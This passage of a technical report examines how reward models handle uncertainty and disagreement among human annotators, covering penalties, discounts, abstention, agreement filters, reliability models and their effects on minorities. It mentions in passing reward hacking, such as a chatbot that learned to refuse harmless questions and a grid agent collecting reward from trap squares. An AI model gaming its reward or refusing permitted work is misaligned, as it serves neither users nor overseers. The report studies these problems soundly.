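The same qualification applies to languages and specialist subjects. Sun and colleagues' model's scores were more uncertain for Chinese and Japanese text, law and mathematics than for the general chat it was trained on. If every Japanese answer to a Japanese question loses the same amount, their order stays the same. But an answer that avoids the penalty, such as a reply in English or a stock refusal, would rise relative to all of them. Sun and colleagues didn't test for this. Their example of reward hacking shows the opposite, because the chatbot that refused harmless questions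 was the one trained without a penalty.

### When people disagree

Some methods count disagreement between people as uncertainty. Suppose a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% rate three answers on a common scale, and the developer subtracts half the standard deviation of each answer's ratings from its score.

| Answer | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Average | Standard deviation | After penalty |
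|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offends the minority | 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Minority's favorite | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The penalty moves both of the other answers from above the neutral one to below it. This protects the minority from an answer it detests, but it also rules out the minority's favorite, which the majority liked only slightly less than the neutral answer.

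The arithmetic behind the table shows how the penalty redistributes influence. With an 80–20 split, the standard deviation is 0.4 times the gap between the two ratings, so the penalty is 0.2 times the gap. Writing $M$ for the majority's rating and $m$ for the minority's, the score after the penalty is

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} 0.6\,M + 0.4\,m & \text{if the majority likes the answer more,}\\ 1.0\,M + 0\,m & \text{if the minority likes it more.}\end{cases}$$

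The minority gets twice its share of the weight when it objects to an answer, but no weight when it favors one. Its favorite answer would score 0.20 whether the minority rated it 1 or 10.

The same penalty can give a smaller minority negative weight. If the split is 95–5, the minority's weight is 0.16 when it objects to an answer, about three times its share, and −0.06 when it favors one. The more those people like the answer, the lower its score, so they would do better to understate how much they like it. In general, a minority with share $q$ has negative weight on its favorites whenever $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 for a minority of 20% and 0.23 for one of 5%.

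Such a penalty suits questions where the worst outcome is an answer that some people find harmful, because an objection then deserves extra weight. It is much less suited to matters of taste or need, because a minority that can block answers but never promote them ends up with bland answers that nobody minds.

Another difficulty is that comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. Suppose that low-income students, who make up 20% of the college-admissions chatbot's customers, value mentioning the Pell Grant 5 points more than omitting it, while everyone else values mentioning it 0.2 points less. If the developer scores omission as 0 for everybody, mentioning the grant averages 0.84, but the penalty lowers this to −0.20, so the chatbot learns to omit it. If the developer instead scores mentioning the grant as 0 for everybody, omission falls to −1.88 after the penalty, so the chatbot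 learns to mention it. Both versions describe the same people and predict the same comparisons, but the choice of zero determines which answer looks controversial and is therefore penalized.

### Risk-averse use of reward distributions

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning avoids choosing a zero by hand. It gives each answer a distribution of scores that reflects disagreement and other hidden context. To predict a comparison, the model draws each answer's score independently. With many answers, this assumption lets it identify which answers' scores vary. But a real person's scores for different answers aren't independent, since a student who badly wants to hear about the Pell Grant will also like other answers about paying for college.

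A developer can then be risk-averse and judge each answer by a low point in its score distribution, such as the score it exceeds 99% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Using prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, they measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model did so 25% of the time. One version of the distributional model did so 32% of the time when answers were judged by their average score and 13% when they were judged by the low point. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% either way, against 68.2% for the standard model.

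Most people would want a strong veto here. The helpfulness data favored the harmful answers, the harmlessness data opposed them, and the lowest score reflected the harmlessness data. In the 80–20 table, the rule gives each answer the lower of the two groups' ratings, so the minority's favorite scores 0.2 and again loses to the neutral answer. MaxMin-RLHF also favors the worst-off group, but it compares groups by their average reward over all questions, so a minority can get its way on some questions in return for giving way on others. Taking the lowest rating separately for each answer rules out that exchange.

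### Discounting disputed or unusual answers

Other methods scale a score down instead of subtracting from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is an ensemble's average estimate of an action's value, $\sigma_m$ is the spread of the ensemble and $\sigma_h$ is the spread of human ratings. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of uncertainty counts.

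The main experiment put a simulated agent on a grid where certain "trap" squares paid a reward even though entering them was bad. In the last 100 episodes, an ordinary learning algorithm entered traps about 4,290 times, while the one with the uncertainty discount entered them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. A test on a smaller grid separated the two sources of uncertainty. Trap visits fell from about 16 to 4 when the discount used only the ensemble's spread, to 9 when it used only the annotators' spread, and to nearly zero when it used both.

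The experiment used three simulated annotators. One rated the traps accurately, one always rated them as mildly appealing, and one rated them erratically. The experiment was designed so that disagreement reliably indicated a trap. No square was good for some annotators and bad for others, so the result can't show how the discount affects honest differences in taste.

When rewards are learned from comparisons, dividing also makes the winner depend on where zero is set. Suppose answer A has an uncertain score of 2, which is halved to 1, and answer B has a certain score of 1.5, which is unchanged. B wins. Subtracting 10 from both original scores changes no predicted comparison, but halving now raises A's score from −8 to −4 while B's stays at −8.5, so A wins. The discount works as intended only when scores are positive and zero has a fixed meaning.

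*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes how Pan, Yang and colleagues reduce the effect of answers they call "atypical, hard-to-judge". They start from a common training method in which the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, and a long answer full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so training discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the bad one.

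Pan and colleagues multiply each answer's distance from the average by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where the signal variance estimates real differences in quality within the group and the noise variance reflects the uncertainty of that answer's score. This is shrinkage again, applied to answers instead of people. If an answer's noise variance is three times the signal variance, training moves the chatbot toward or away from it only a quarter as much. An uncertain answer with a low score benefits, which it would not under subtraction. But an unusual answer that some users really do prefer gets only a quarter of the encouragement that a familiar one would get.

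Their tests don't show what effect this has. They measured only how well the reward model predicted existing ratings for the least uncertain half of the answers, which leaves out the unusual ones, and the test involved no chatbot training. On one dataset, the model explained 0.543 of the variation in ratings, compared with 0.527 for the best earlier method. They say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but in the closing discussion they leave broader tests of chatbot training to future work.

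The studies of penalties and discounts described so far report their main results as averages over answers, prompts or training runs, which don't show how the methods affect different groups of people. Mukherjee and colleagues do report results by group for a method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, but that method also shares features between groups, so their comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

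### What abstaining models do to groups

The closest direct evidence comes from classifiers that abstain, or give no prediction, when their confidence is low. Abstaining and penalizing both assume that it is safer to avoid uncertain cases.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that could abstain when unsure, using five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five. When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. On a task of recognizing hair color in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

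Answering only when confident can lower a model's accuracy for a group if the model is often confidently wrong about that group. Suppose it is right about 60 of 100 people, 30 of them with high confidence, and wrong about the other 40, also 30 with high confidence. If it answers only when confident, its accuracy for the group falls from 60% to 50%. In the X-ray data, models had learned to associate fluid around the lung with the tubes used to drain it, so they did badly on patients who had the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

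A reward model can also be confidently wrong about what a minority prefers. If thousands of comparisons come from people who like brief answers, the models in an ensemble will all score brief answers higher, and the penalty will be tiny. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ensembles failed to register disagreement even when the researchers reversed some of the training labels. An ensemble-based penalty therefore does little for people whose preferences are heavily outnumbered in the data.

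The uncertainty of Sun and colleagues' own model did respond to the reversed labels, rising until half were reversed and then falling as the model came to predict the opposite preference with confidence. But 20% of labels reversed at random affect the model in much the same way as 20% from a minority that sincerely disagrees, so its uncertainty can show that an answer is disputed but not whether the dissenters made a mistake.

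Abstention doesn't always widen gaps. When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining improved accuracy for all of them, though that training requires knowing who belongs to which group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, found on standard fairness datasets that abstaining reduced errors but not the imbalance in outcomes between groups. On tasks that predict a number, such as a test score, they reported an uncertainty estimate with every prediction instead of abstaining. Well-calibrated estimates improved a fairness measure that takes uncertainty into account, without any other correction. These results don't contradict those of Jones and colleagues, who compared groups' accuracy rather than the outcomes they receive.

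All of this evidence comes from tasks with correct answers, so it applies to preferences only by analogy. Still, it suggests checking the reward model's accuracy for each person or group before adding a penalty.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines abstention under UK equality law, using hypothetical cases about lending and reoffending. If a lender's model withholds predictions that exceed an uncertainty threshold, applicants from groups with little past data will more often wait for a loan officer's unaided decision, even when they are as creditworthy as others. The paper argues that such a threshold risks unlawful discrimination even though it mentions no group. It favours showing the officer every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones, which is easier to defend legally, but leaves open whether flags improve decisions. The equivalent in reward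 learning would be to leave an uncertain score unchanged and mark the answer for more comparisons.

### Collecting more comparisons instead

Developers can collect more data to remove uncertainty that a penalty would leave in place. *RewardUQ* describes active learning, in which the developer uses uncertainty to decide which answers people should compare next. The rarely compared answer in the earlier example has a score of 0.65 from 16 comparisons. If that score held, the answer would overtake the well-known one after 85 more comparisons, which would cost about $85 or more at a dollar or more per human judgment. That is cheap for a question that many people ask but expensive for each of a million rare ones, so developers will probably keep using penalties for the rare ones.

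When comparisons come from a chatbot's own answers, a penalty can also keep the data scarce. A chatbot that has learned to avoid an answer seldom shows it, so people rarely compare it and its score stays uncertain. Hahami and colleagues' formula has a counterpart that raises uncertain scores instead of lowering them. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$, the rarely compared answer would score 0.90 and the often compared one 0.65. A developer can apply the penalty in the chatbot that the public uses and the bonus when choosing which answers to show annotators.

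The extra comparisons should come from people who ask that kind of question, especially those who have given few comparisons so far. If the four active people in the ten-person example supplied them all, the count would rise and the penalty would shrink, but only the estimate of those four people's preferences would become more certain. The developer would also have given those four more weight in the pooled fit.

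More data won't settle a disagreement, so a developer who keeps collecting data wherever ratings vary will spend the budget on questions that are simply controversial. Extra comparisons on those questions are still useful if the developer records who made them, because the developer can then see whether the same people dissent each time and what they want instead.

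## Filtering by agreement: disputed comparisons and dissenting annotators

A developer can also remove or reduce disagreement in the data before training starts. It can drop questions on which annotators disagreed, hire only annotators who agree with its own researchers, or give less weight to annotators who often depart from the consensus. These methods reduce the influence of careless annotators, but also of careful ones with different preferences, because both disagree with the majority.

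### Dropping disputed questions

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer brief answers, 20% prefer detailed ones, and everyone judges consistently. Five randomly chosen annotators judge each pair of answers. The table shows what a reward model learns if the developer keeps all the judgments, replaces each set of five with its majority verdict, or keeps only the pairs on which all five agreed. The last column assumes the chatbot gave both kinds of answer equally often before retraining at $\tau = 1$.

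| Data used | Labels favoring detail | Score gap in favor of brevity | Brief answers for each detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 20% | 1.39 | 4 |
| Majority verdicts | 5.8% | 2.79 | 16 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 0.1% | 6.93 | 1,024 |

All five people prefer brevity with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, and all five prefer detail with probability $0.2^5 \approx 0.0003$. Keeping only unanimous pairs therefore removes about two thirds of the data, and almost all the remaining pairs favor brevity. Requiring $k$ people to agree multiplies the score gap by $k$. Training usually stops before the gap reaches 6.93, so the last row is an extreme case, but any filter of this kind pushes the reward toward the majority's preference.

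The filter is attractive because, by the same arithmetic, keeping only unanimous pairs would raise label accuracy from 80% to 99.9% if the 20% were mistakes instead of preferences.

In the ten-person example, people split six to four, so a unanimity rule would remove all 230 comparisons. The reward model would then have to score A and B by their resemblance to answers in other comparisons, and none of the ten people would influence the choice between A and B.

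*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about how they collect and filter preference data. In the clearest case of dropping comparisons, Anthropic in 2022 excluded every pair for which the annotator had reported only the weakest level of preference. This rule filters by the strength of one person's preference, not by disagreement between people. It still reduces the influence of annotators who often see little difference between answers, because fewer of their comparisons remain.

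### Screening annotators before they start

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Chalkidis reports that the company screened applicants mainly by how closely their answer rankings and sensitive-content flags matched those of its own researchers. It also wanted a diverse group that could recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the result reflected their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

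A screening test at Meta shows how strict such a requirement can be. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) hired people to compare their finished chatbot's answers with those of other chatbots. Four in-house researchers judged 200 pairs of answers, and the team tested applicants on ten pairs on which all four had agreed. Applicants had to agree with the researchers more than 85% of the time, with "neither" counting as half an agreement, and explain each choice in writing. The team hired 29 of 1,000 applicants.

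With ten questions, a score above 85% requires at least nine points. An applicant who picks answers at random has about a 1% chance of passing, so the test screens out nearly everyone who answers without reading. An applicant who agrees with the researchers on 95% of such questions passes 91% of the time, and one who agrees on 80% passes 38% of the time. Suppose a fifth of applicants agree only 80% of the time because their tastes are somewhat different, though they are just as careful as the rest, who agree 95% of the time. That fifth would make up only 9% of those who pass.

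Li and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions their researchers answered unanimously, since a dissenting answer to those is more likely to be a mistake. But four colleagues can also agree because they have similar tastes. The written explanations are a better check on care, since someone can give a good reason for an unpopular choice. A developer who wanted to keep careful dissenters could rely on the explanations and drop the agreement threshold. The 29 people judged the finished model and didn't label its training data, so the screening affected what counted as success but not what the chatbot learned.

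Anthropic, however, did not filter workers by agreement in 2022, according to Chalkidis, because it hoped to get more diverse data. It did favor the most prolific workers. This avoided excluding people for dissenting but concentrated influence among those who did the most work. The surveyed companies disclose very little in later reports about how they choose annotators, so their practices may have changed since 2022 and 2023.

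Screening can also affect what people say after they are hired. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who guess what the client wants because they fear losing pay. If an annotator hides her real preference, her data look consistent and no later analysis can recover that preference.

### Estimating who is reliable

Reliability models do without a fixed answer key. They estimate the right answers and the annotators' reliability together, in a loop:

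1. Guess the right label for each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator by how often they gave the guessed label.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with high scores.
4. Repeat the scoring and guessing until the results stop changing.

Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. It gives each annotator $j$ a table of probabilities, where $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that they answer $k$ when the right label is $t$. The table can capture a habit, such as calling too many things offensive. If $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is overall and $y_j$ is the answer that annotator $j$ gave, the probability that $t$ is right for a question is

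$$\gamma_t = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}}{\sum_{s} \pi_s \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,y_j}}.$$

MACE, from 2013, uses a simpler model of annotators. Annotator $j$ gives the right label with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise "spams", picking a label from a personal distribution without regard to the question. The estimate of $\theta_j$ is the annotator's competence score.

Both methods assume that each question has one right label. To see what this does to a minority, suppose that 80% of annotators belong to one group and 20% to another, and that the groups want opposite answers on a fifth of the questions. Everyone is equally careful and slips 5% of the time. If the guesses settle on the majority's answers, a majority member matches them 95% of the time. A minority member matches them

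$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 77\%$$

of the time, and so looks more than four times as error-prone.

With two equally common labels, the formula for $\gamma_t$ becomes a weighted vote in which an annotator who matches the guesses at rate $a$ has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. That is 2.94 for a majority member and 1.21 for a minority member. Suppose three minority members and two majority members judge a question on which the groups differ. The minority members' weights total 3.6 and the majority members' total 5.9, so the method returns the majority's answer even though three of the five annotators rejected it.

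More disagreement makes this worse. If the groups differed on 60% of questions, a minority member would match the guesses only 41% of the time, and their weight would be −0.36. A Dawid-Skene model would then treat their choice of A as evidence for B. MACE can't reverse answers this way, but it would treat most of the minority member's answers as spam.

The people who label the most questions have the most influence on the guesses. In the ten-person example, six people prefer B, but 200 of the 230 comparisons favor A. If different mixtures of these people's comparisons decide many similar questions, most guesses will be A, and the six people who prefer B will get the low scores. In that case the majority loses influence twice, first because it supplied little data and again because it disagrees with the people who supplied a lot.

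### Reliability weights in language model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies the Dawid-Skene loop to comparisons between chatbot answers. Each annotator can prefer either answer or call it a tie. The method finds the most probable "true" verdict for each pair, drops the pair if that verdict is a tie, and otherwise trains the chatbot on the winning answer.

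It then reduces the weight of pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. If $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, leaving out ties, the agreement score is

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The pair's weight in training is $\frac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big)$, where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement. With $\lambda = 1$ and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one pair 0.64 and a three-to-two pair 0.51.

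A disputed pair therefore keeps more than half of a unanimous pair's weight, but all of that weight goes to the majority's answer. In a pooled fit, a three-to-two vote supplies three comparisons for one answer and two for the other. Here, the two dissenting votes only reduce the weight of the winning answer. If the same side always wins on a certain kind of question, the lower weight slows the chatbot's learning but doesn't train it toward what the other side wanted.

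The method also drops many more pairs. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, simple averaging of the votes produced ties in 12% of pairs, while the reliability model produced ties in 29%. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. The paper describes these pairs as ambiguous and inconsistent. Some presumably are, but a pair would look the same if two groups of careful people wanted different things.

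The filtering raised benchmark scores in 32 of 36 cases, across two language models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. It was 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the agreement weights, so most of the gain came from the new verdicts and the dropped ties. These benchmarks use a language model as judge and produce one average score, so they can't show whether answers got worse for people whose votes the method overruled.

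Annotators who label few pairs are at particular risk of being discounted. Reliability scores on MultiPref averaged 0.65, but a few annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled very few pairs. Each score is the average of three accuracy rates, one for each possible verdict, and for someone with only a handful of comparisons, each rate may depend on a single answer. The model cannot mark such a score as uncertain, so it treats annotators with too little data as if they had done poor work.

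HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, which gave six "annotators". They found consistent differences between the positions, and scores mostly improved. But position 3, for example, may have been a different person on every pair, so these gains are hard to attribute to knowing which people are reliable.

### Community Notes

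The social network X scores people against a consensus in public. In its Community Notes program, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, describe the core rules, which X often adjusts. A rater's score rises when their rating matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New participants can rate notes but need a score of 5 to write them.

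A newcomer who keeps disagreeing with the final outcomes therefore never gets to propose a note. The rule also rewards newcomers for predicting a note's final outcome, which is a different task from judging whether the note helps.

X has reason to be wary of bad raters. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 15,000 simulated datasets in which even a small share of low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

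Community Notes also requires more than a majority vote. In the pilot, the notes with the most "helpful" ratings appeared under posts, and participants tended to favor notes from their own political side. X then introduced a "bridging" algorithm, which uses past ratings to place people along a spectrum of opinion. A note now appears only if enough people with opposing views rate it helpful, so a large faction can't get a note shown on its own. This protects a minority whose disagreement falls along the spectrum. Someone who disagrees with both sides, or for reasons unrelated to the spectrum, still loses points.

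### Letting each group have its own answer

The problem comes from MACE's assumption that each question has one true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead gives each question a separate true label for each group of annotators and scores annotators only against their own group. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with the rest of her group keeps a high score, while one who disagrees with everyone gets a low score.

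To test this, the researchers simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. The annotators labeled 500 items with one of two labels, and each item got five labels, so each person supplied about 17. On "divisive" items, the two groups held opposite opinions. The researchers varied the share of divisive items from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%. Since they had set everyone's true opinions, they could check how often each method recovered them.

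NUTMEG was compared with majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other reliability models. All six methods recovered the majority's opinions well, but the five older ones became steadily worse at recovering the minority's as the share of divisive items rose. A method that always returns the majority's label is right about the minority only on items where the groups agree, so if 60% of items are divisive, it gets at most 40% of the minority's labels right. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels at every level of disagreement and lost little accuracy for the majority.

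NUTMEG also estimated competence better, with an average correlation between estimated and true competence of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Neither correlation differed significantly between majority and minority members. MACE could still have scored the minority lower, because underrating every minority member by the same amount wouldn't change the correlation within the group. The loss of the minority's labels is more direct evidence of harm.

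NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data about the minority. When five people are drawn at random from this population for each item, 33% of items get no label from the minority and another 41% get exactly one. A single label is little evidence for deciding whether the group disagrees with the majority or one person made a mistake. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% lowered accuracy for the minority by about 4% on average. For items that a group never labeled, NUTMEG can infer an answer from similar items that the group did label, which is another case of guessing a person's preferences from other data.

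A second experiment measured how many labels a small group needs. With a fifth of items divisive and 10% spam, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group that made up 10%, it would have needed more than 15. In both cases the group supplies at least 1.5 labels per item on average, which suggests that accuracy for the group depends on its own labels. A developer can get these much more cheaply by assigning members of the group to each item than by collecting 15 labels per item from the whole pool of annotators.

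Using real data, Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how different demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of text. For politeness, cleaning the labels with NUTMEG gave better predictions than MACE, majority voting or no cleaning. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference, perhaps because people disagreed as much within demographic groups as between them.

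NUTMEG requires the developer to know which group each annotator belongs to, and it assumes that everyone in a group agrees. It can therefore protect the views of a minority group but not those of an atypical user. If the woman who hates bullet points belongs to no recorded group that shares her view, NUTMEG will score her as incompetent, just as MACE would.

### Is dissent a mistake?

How much harm these filters do depends on how often dissenting annotators are wrong. The best evidence comes from the labeling of offensive text, because researchers there have often kept every annotator's answer.

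Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that led to their choice. Annotators disagreed about 49% of the training posts. For 43% of the disputed test posts, all three saw a problem but split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

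Pairs of annotators who chose different labels overlapped in the words they marked about as much as pairs who chose the same label. We would expect less overlap if these annotators had been careless or had misread the posts. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of words that both annotators marked by the number that either marked, so identical choices score 1. Pairs who chose different labels averaged 0.59, and pairs who chose the same label averaged 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

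The annotators had apparently read the same thing but set different thresholds. The study had three annotators per post and no information about who they were, so it can't show whether someone's threshold reflects a settled value, a reading of the instructions, or a choice they would make differently on another day. But it is evidence against inattention as the main cause of the disagreement.

Dropping disputed posts from this dataset would also change its content. In the test portion, annotators disagreed about 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful ones and 36% of normal ones. Keeping only the unanimous posts would cut the share labeled offensive from 28% to 18%. Training data filtered this way would contain few of the borderline posts that moderators find hard.

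Keeping the disagreement in the labels didn't solve the problem by itself. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels, one on the proportions of votes and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three did much worse on disputed posts than on agreed ones. The per-annotator classifier did worst, at 55% on disputed posts and 83% on agreed ones. It averaged its outputs across annotators, which can hide minority views again. However, it was less confident in its errors than the majority-label classifier, averaging 50% confidence compared with 71% on errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive.

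Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, asked more directly whether outvoted labels were valid. They sampled 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets about sexism, and an expert judged whether each minority label had a reasonable justification. The expert found valid disagreement in 69% of the posts from one dataset and 76% from the other. GPT-3.5, an older language model, agreed with the expert 87% of the time.

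On these figures, a filter that removed all dissent would discard two or three defensible labels for every mistaken one. The estimate is rough because an expert can often justify even a label chosen at random, and the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to explain a label only if it was valid. Many of the valid disagreements in the second dataset arose because several labels fit the post and annotators could pick only one.

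The outvoted labels were more often for five kinds of sexism that Pandya and colleagues considered easy to miss and often more harmful, including threats, dehumanization and support for mistreating individual women. These kinds accounted for 26% of posts when the researchers used the least popular label and 11% when they used the most popular one. A majority vote therefore favors the obvious reading of a post, such as a slur, over one that fewer people notice.

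### Who the dissenters are

Studies with demographic data suggest that some people are more likely to dissent than others, which makes filtering by agreement more worrying. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) point out that the group a statement insults may be a small fraction of the annotators, and that its members often judge the statement differently from other annotators. They cite earlier work in which combined labels matched the views of White annotators more closely than those of Black annotators, who were underrepresented. Other studies they cite found that people's race and political views affect what they perceive as racist.

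Their own experiment tested how well such traits predict a person's judgments. A language model predicted how offensive each annotator would find a text on a scale from 0 to 4. Using only the text, its average error was 0.88. Adding the annotator's demographics lowered this to 0.79, and so did adding answers to a short survey about their experiences online, such as whether they had been a target of abuse. Adding both lowered it to 0.69. Dissent is therefore partly predictable. If it came only from carelessness, it wouldn't be, unless some groups were more careless than others. Developers can also use the survey to learn something about likely dissenters without asking about religion or sexual orientation.

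Ivey and colleagues note that demographics account for a good deal of the disagreement in some datasets and very little in others. Race or religion may hardly matter when people compare chatbot answers about recipes or computer code. The evidence about offensive speech applies most directly to comparisons about harm, where a filter may remove the objections of the people an answer could hurt.

Standard measures of data quality add to the pressure to remove dissenting annotators. Munir and colleagues observe that the usual agreement statistics rise when a project drops people who disagree. A team that reports high agreement as proof of good data therefore has an incentive to exclude them. The review also describes how statistical cleaning treats annotators as "noisy sensors", like thermometers that all measure the same temperature. That comparison is fair when the question has a correct answer,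 but not when two people prefer different chatbot answers, because they aren't measuring the same thing.

### Keeping only the disagreement

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) filters out agreement instead of disagreement. The goal was to train separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Mexico, whose people supplied only a small part of the PRISM data. For each country, the method starts from a general reward model and removes every comparison on which that model already agrees with the country's annotators. This leaves only the comparisons on which they disagree, between a third and a half of the data.

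This filter concentrates errors as well as distinctive preferences. Suppose a country's people differ from the general model on 30% of comparisons, and annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons. Out of 100 comparisons, the filter keeps 27 real differences and 7 errors, so the share of errors rises from 10% to 21%.

To limit the damage, Oh and colleagues give less weight to comparisons where the general model disagrees strongly. If $r_{\text{glo}}$ is the general model's score, $y^+$ the answer that the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected, the weight is

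$$W = \min\Big(e^{\left(r_{\text{glo}}(y^+) - r_{\text{glo}}(y^-)\right)/\beta},\; 1\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a comparison that the general model gets wrong by 1 point has a weight of 0.37, and one that it gets wrong by 3 points has a weight of 0.05. The method thus ends up discounting dissent too, though only after removing agreement. A strong disagreement may be a slip or the thing that most distinguishes a country's preferences, and the formula treats both the same way.

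The table shows the percentage of choices that each version predicted correctly, averaged over the seven countries, with a small model from the OpenAssistant project as the general model. The last column covers only comparisons on which a country's people disagreed with the general model.

| Training on the country's data | All comparisons | Distinctive comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6 | – |
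| All comparisons, equal weight | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Reverse filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Reverse filter and weights | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Reverse filter and weights, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Filtering alone made the reward model much better at predicting distinctive preferences, but its overall accuracy fell below chance. If the distinctive comparisons are exactly those the general model gets wrong, these averages imply that the filtered model was right on only about 35% of the other comparisons. Because it was trained only on disagreements, it had learned to contradict the general model even where the country's people agreed with that model.

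Adding the weights fixed most of this. The untuned version matched ordinary training across all comparisons and beat it by 13 points on distinctive ones, using at most half the data. The tuned version had the best overall accuracy, but it beat ordinary training by only 1.3 points and did slightly worse than it in two of the seven countries. Compared with the untuned version, it gained 0.7 points overall but lost 12 on distinctive comparisons. Oh and colleagues think a model that scores very high on distinctive comparisons may be biased toward extreme views, so they don't see that drop as purely a loss. But a developer who chose between the two versions by average accuracy would lose nearly all of the improvement on the preferences that set each country apart.

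## When reliability can justify unequal weight

The usual case for discounting some people's data has three premises: the data are evidence about some quantity, some people's data are more accurate about it than others', and more accurate data should count more. The third premise is ordinary statistics, and the second is true of almost any measurement. The argument therefore depends on the first, because nobody can call a judgment accurate without saying what it is meant to measure. A woman who prefers brief answers isn't making a mistake just because most people prefer detailed ones.

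### A question with a right answer

Suppose the quantity is the right answer to a two-way question, and judge $i$ gives it with probability $p_i$. In 1982, Nitzan and Paroush showed that the best way to combine the judges is a weighted vote with weights

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, list the assumptions: the judges err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the developer knows each $p_i$. The logarithm comes from multiplying odds. If a judge who is right 90% of the time picks A, that choice is nine times as likely when A is right as when B is, so it multiplies the odds on A by nine. Each further judge's choice multiplies the odds again, which is equivalent to adding logarithms.

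Equal weight can make a group less accurate when a question has a correct answer. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second, but not six. If she picks A and all five pick B, A is still slightly more likely to be right, at 54%. With these weights, the group of six always follows its best judge and is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, and a coin flip to break ties, it would be right only 77% of the time.

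Under the rule, repeating an answer adds no weight. Suppose A and B in the ten-person example were rival answers to a factual question. Someone who has misread a dosage table will make the same mistake 50 times, so 50 identical answers from one person are little better than one. If the six people who chose B are each right 60% of the time, A should win only if the four who chose it are each right at least 65% of the time. The pooled fit gives A a lead of 200 to 30 without any check on whether those four are that accurate.

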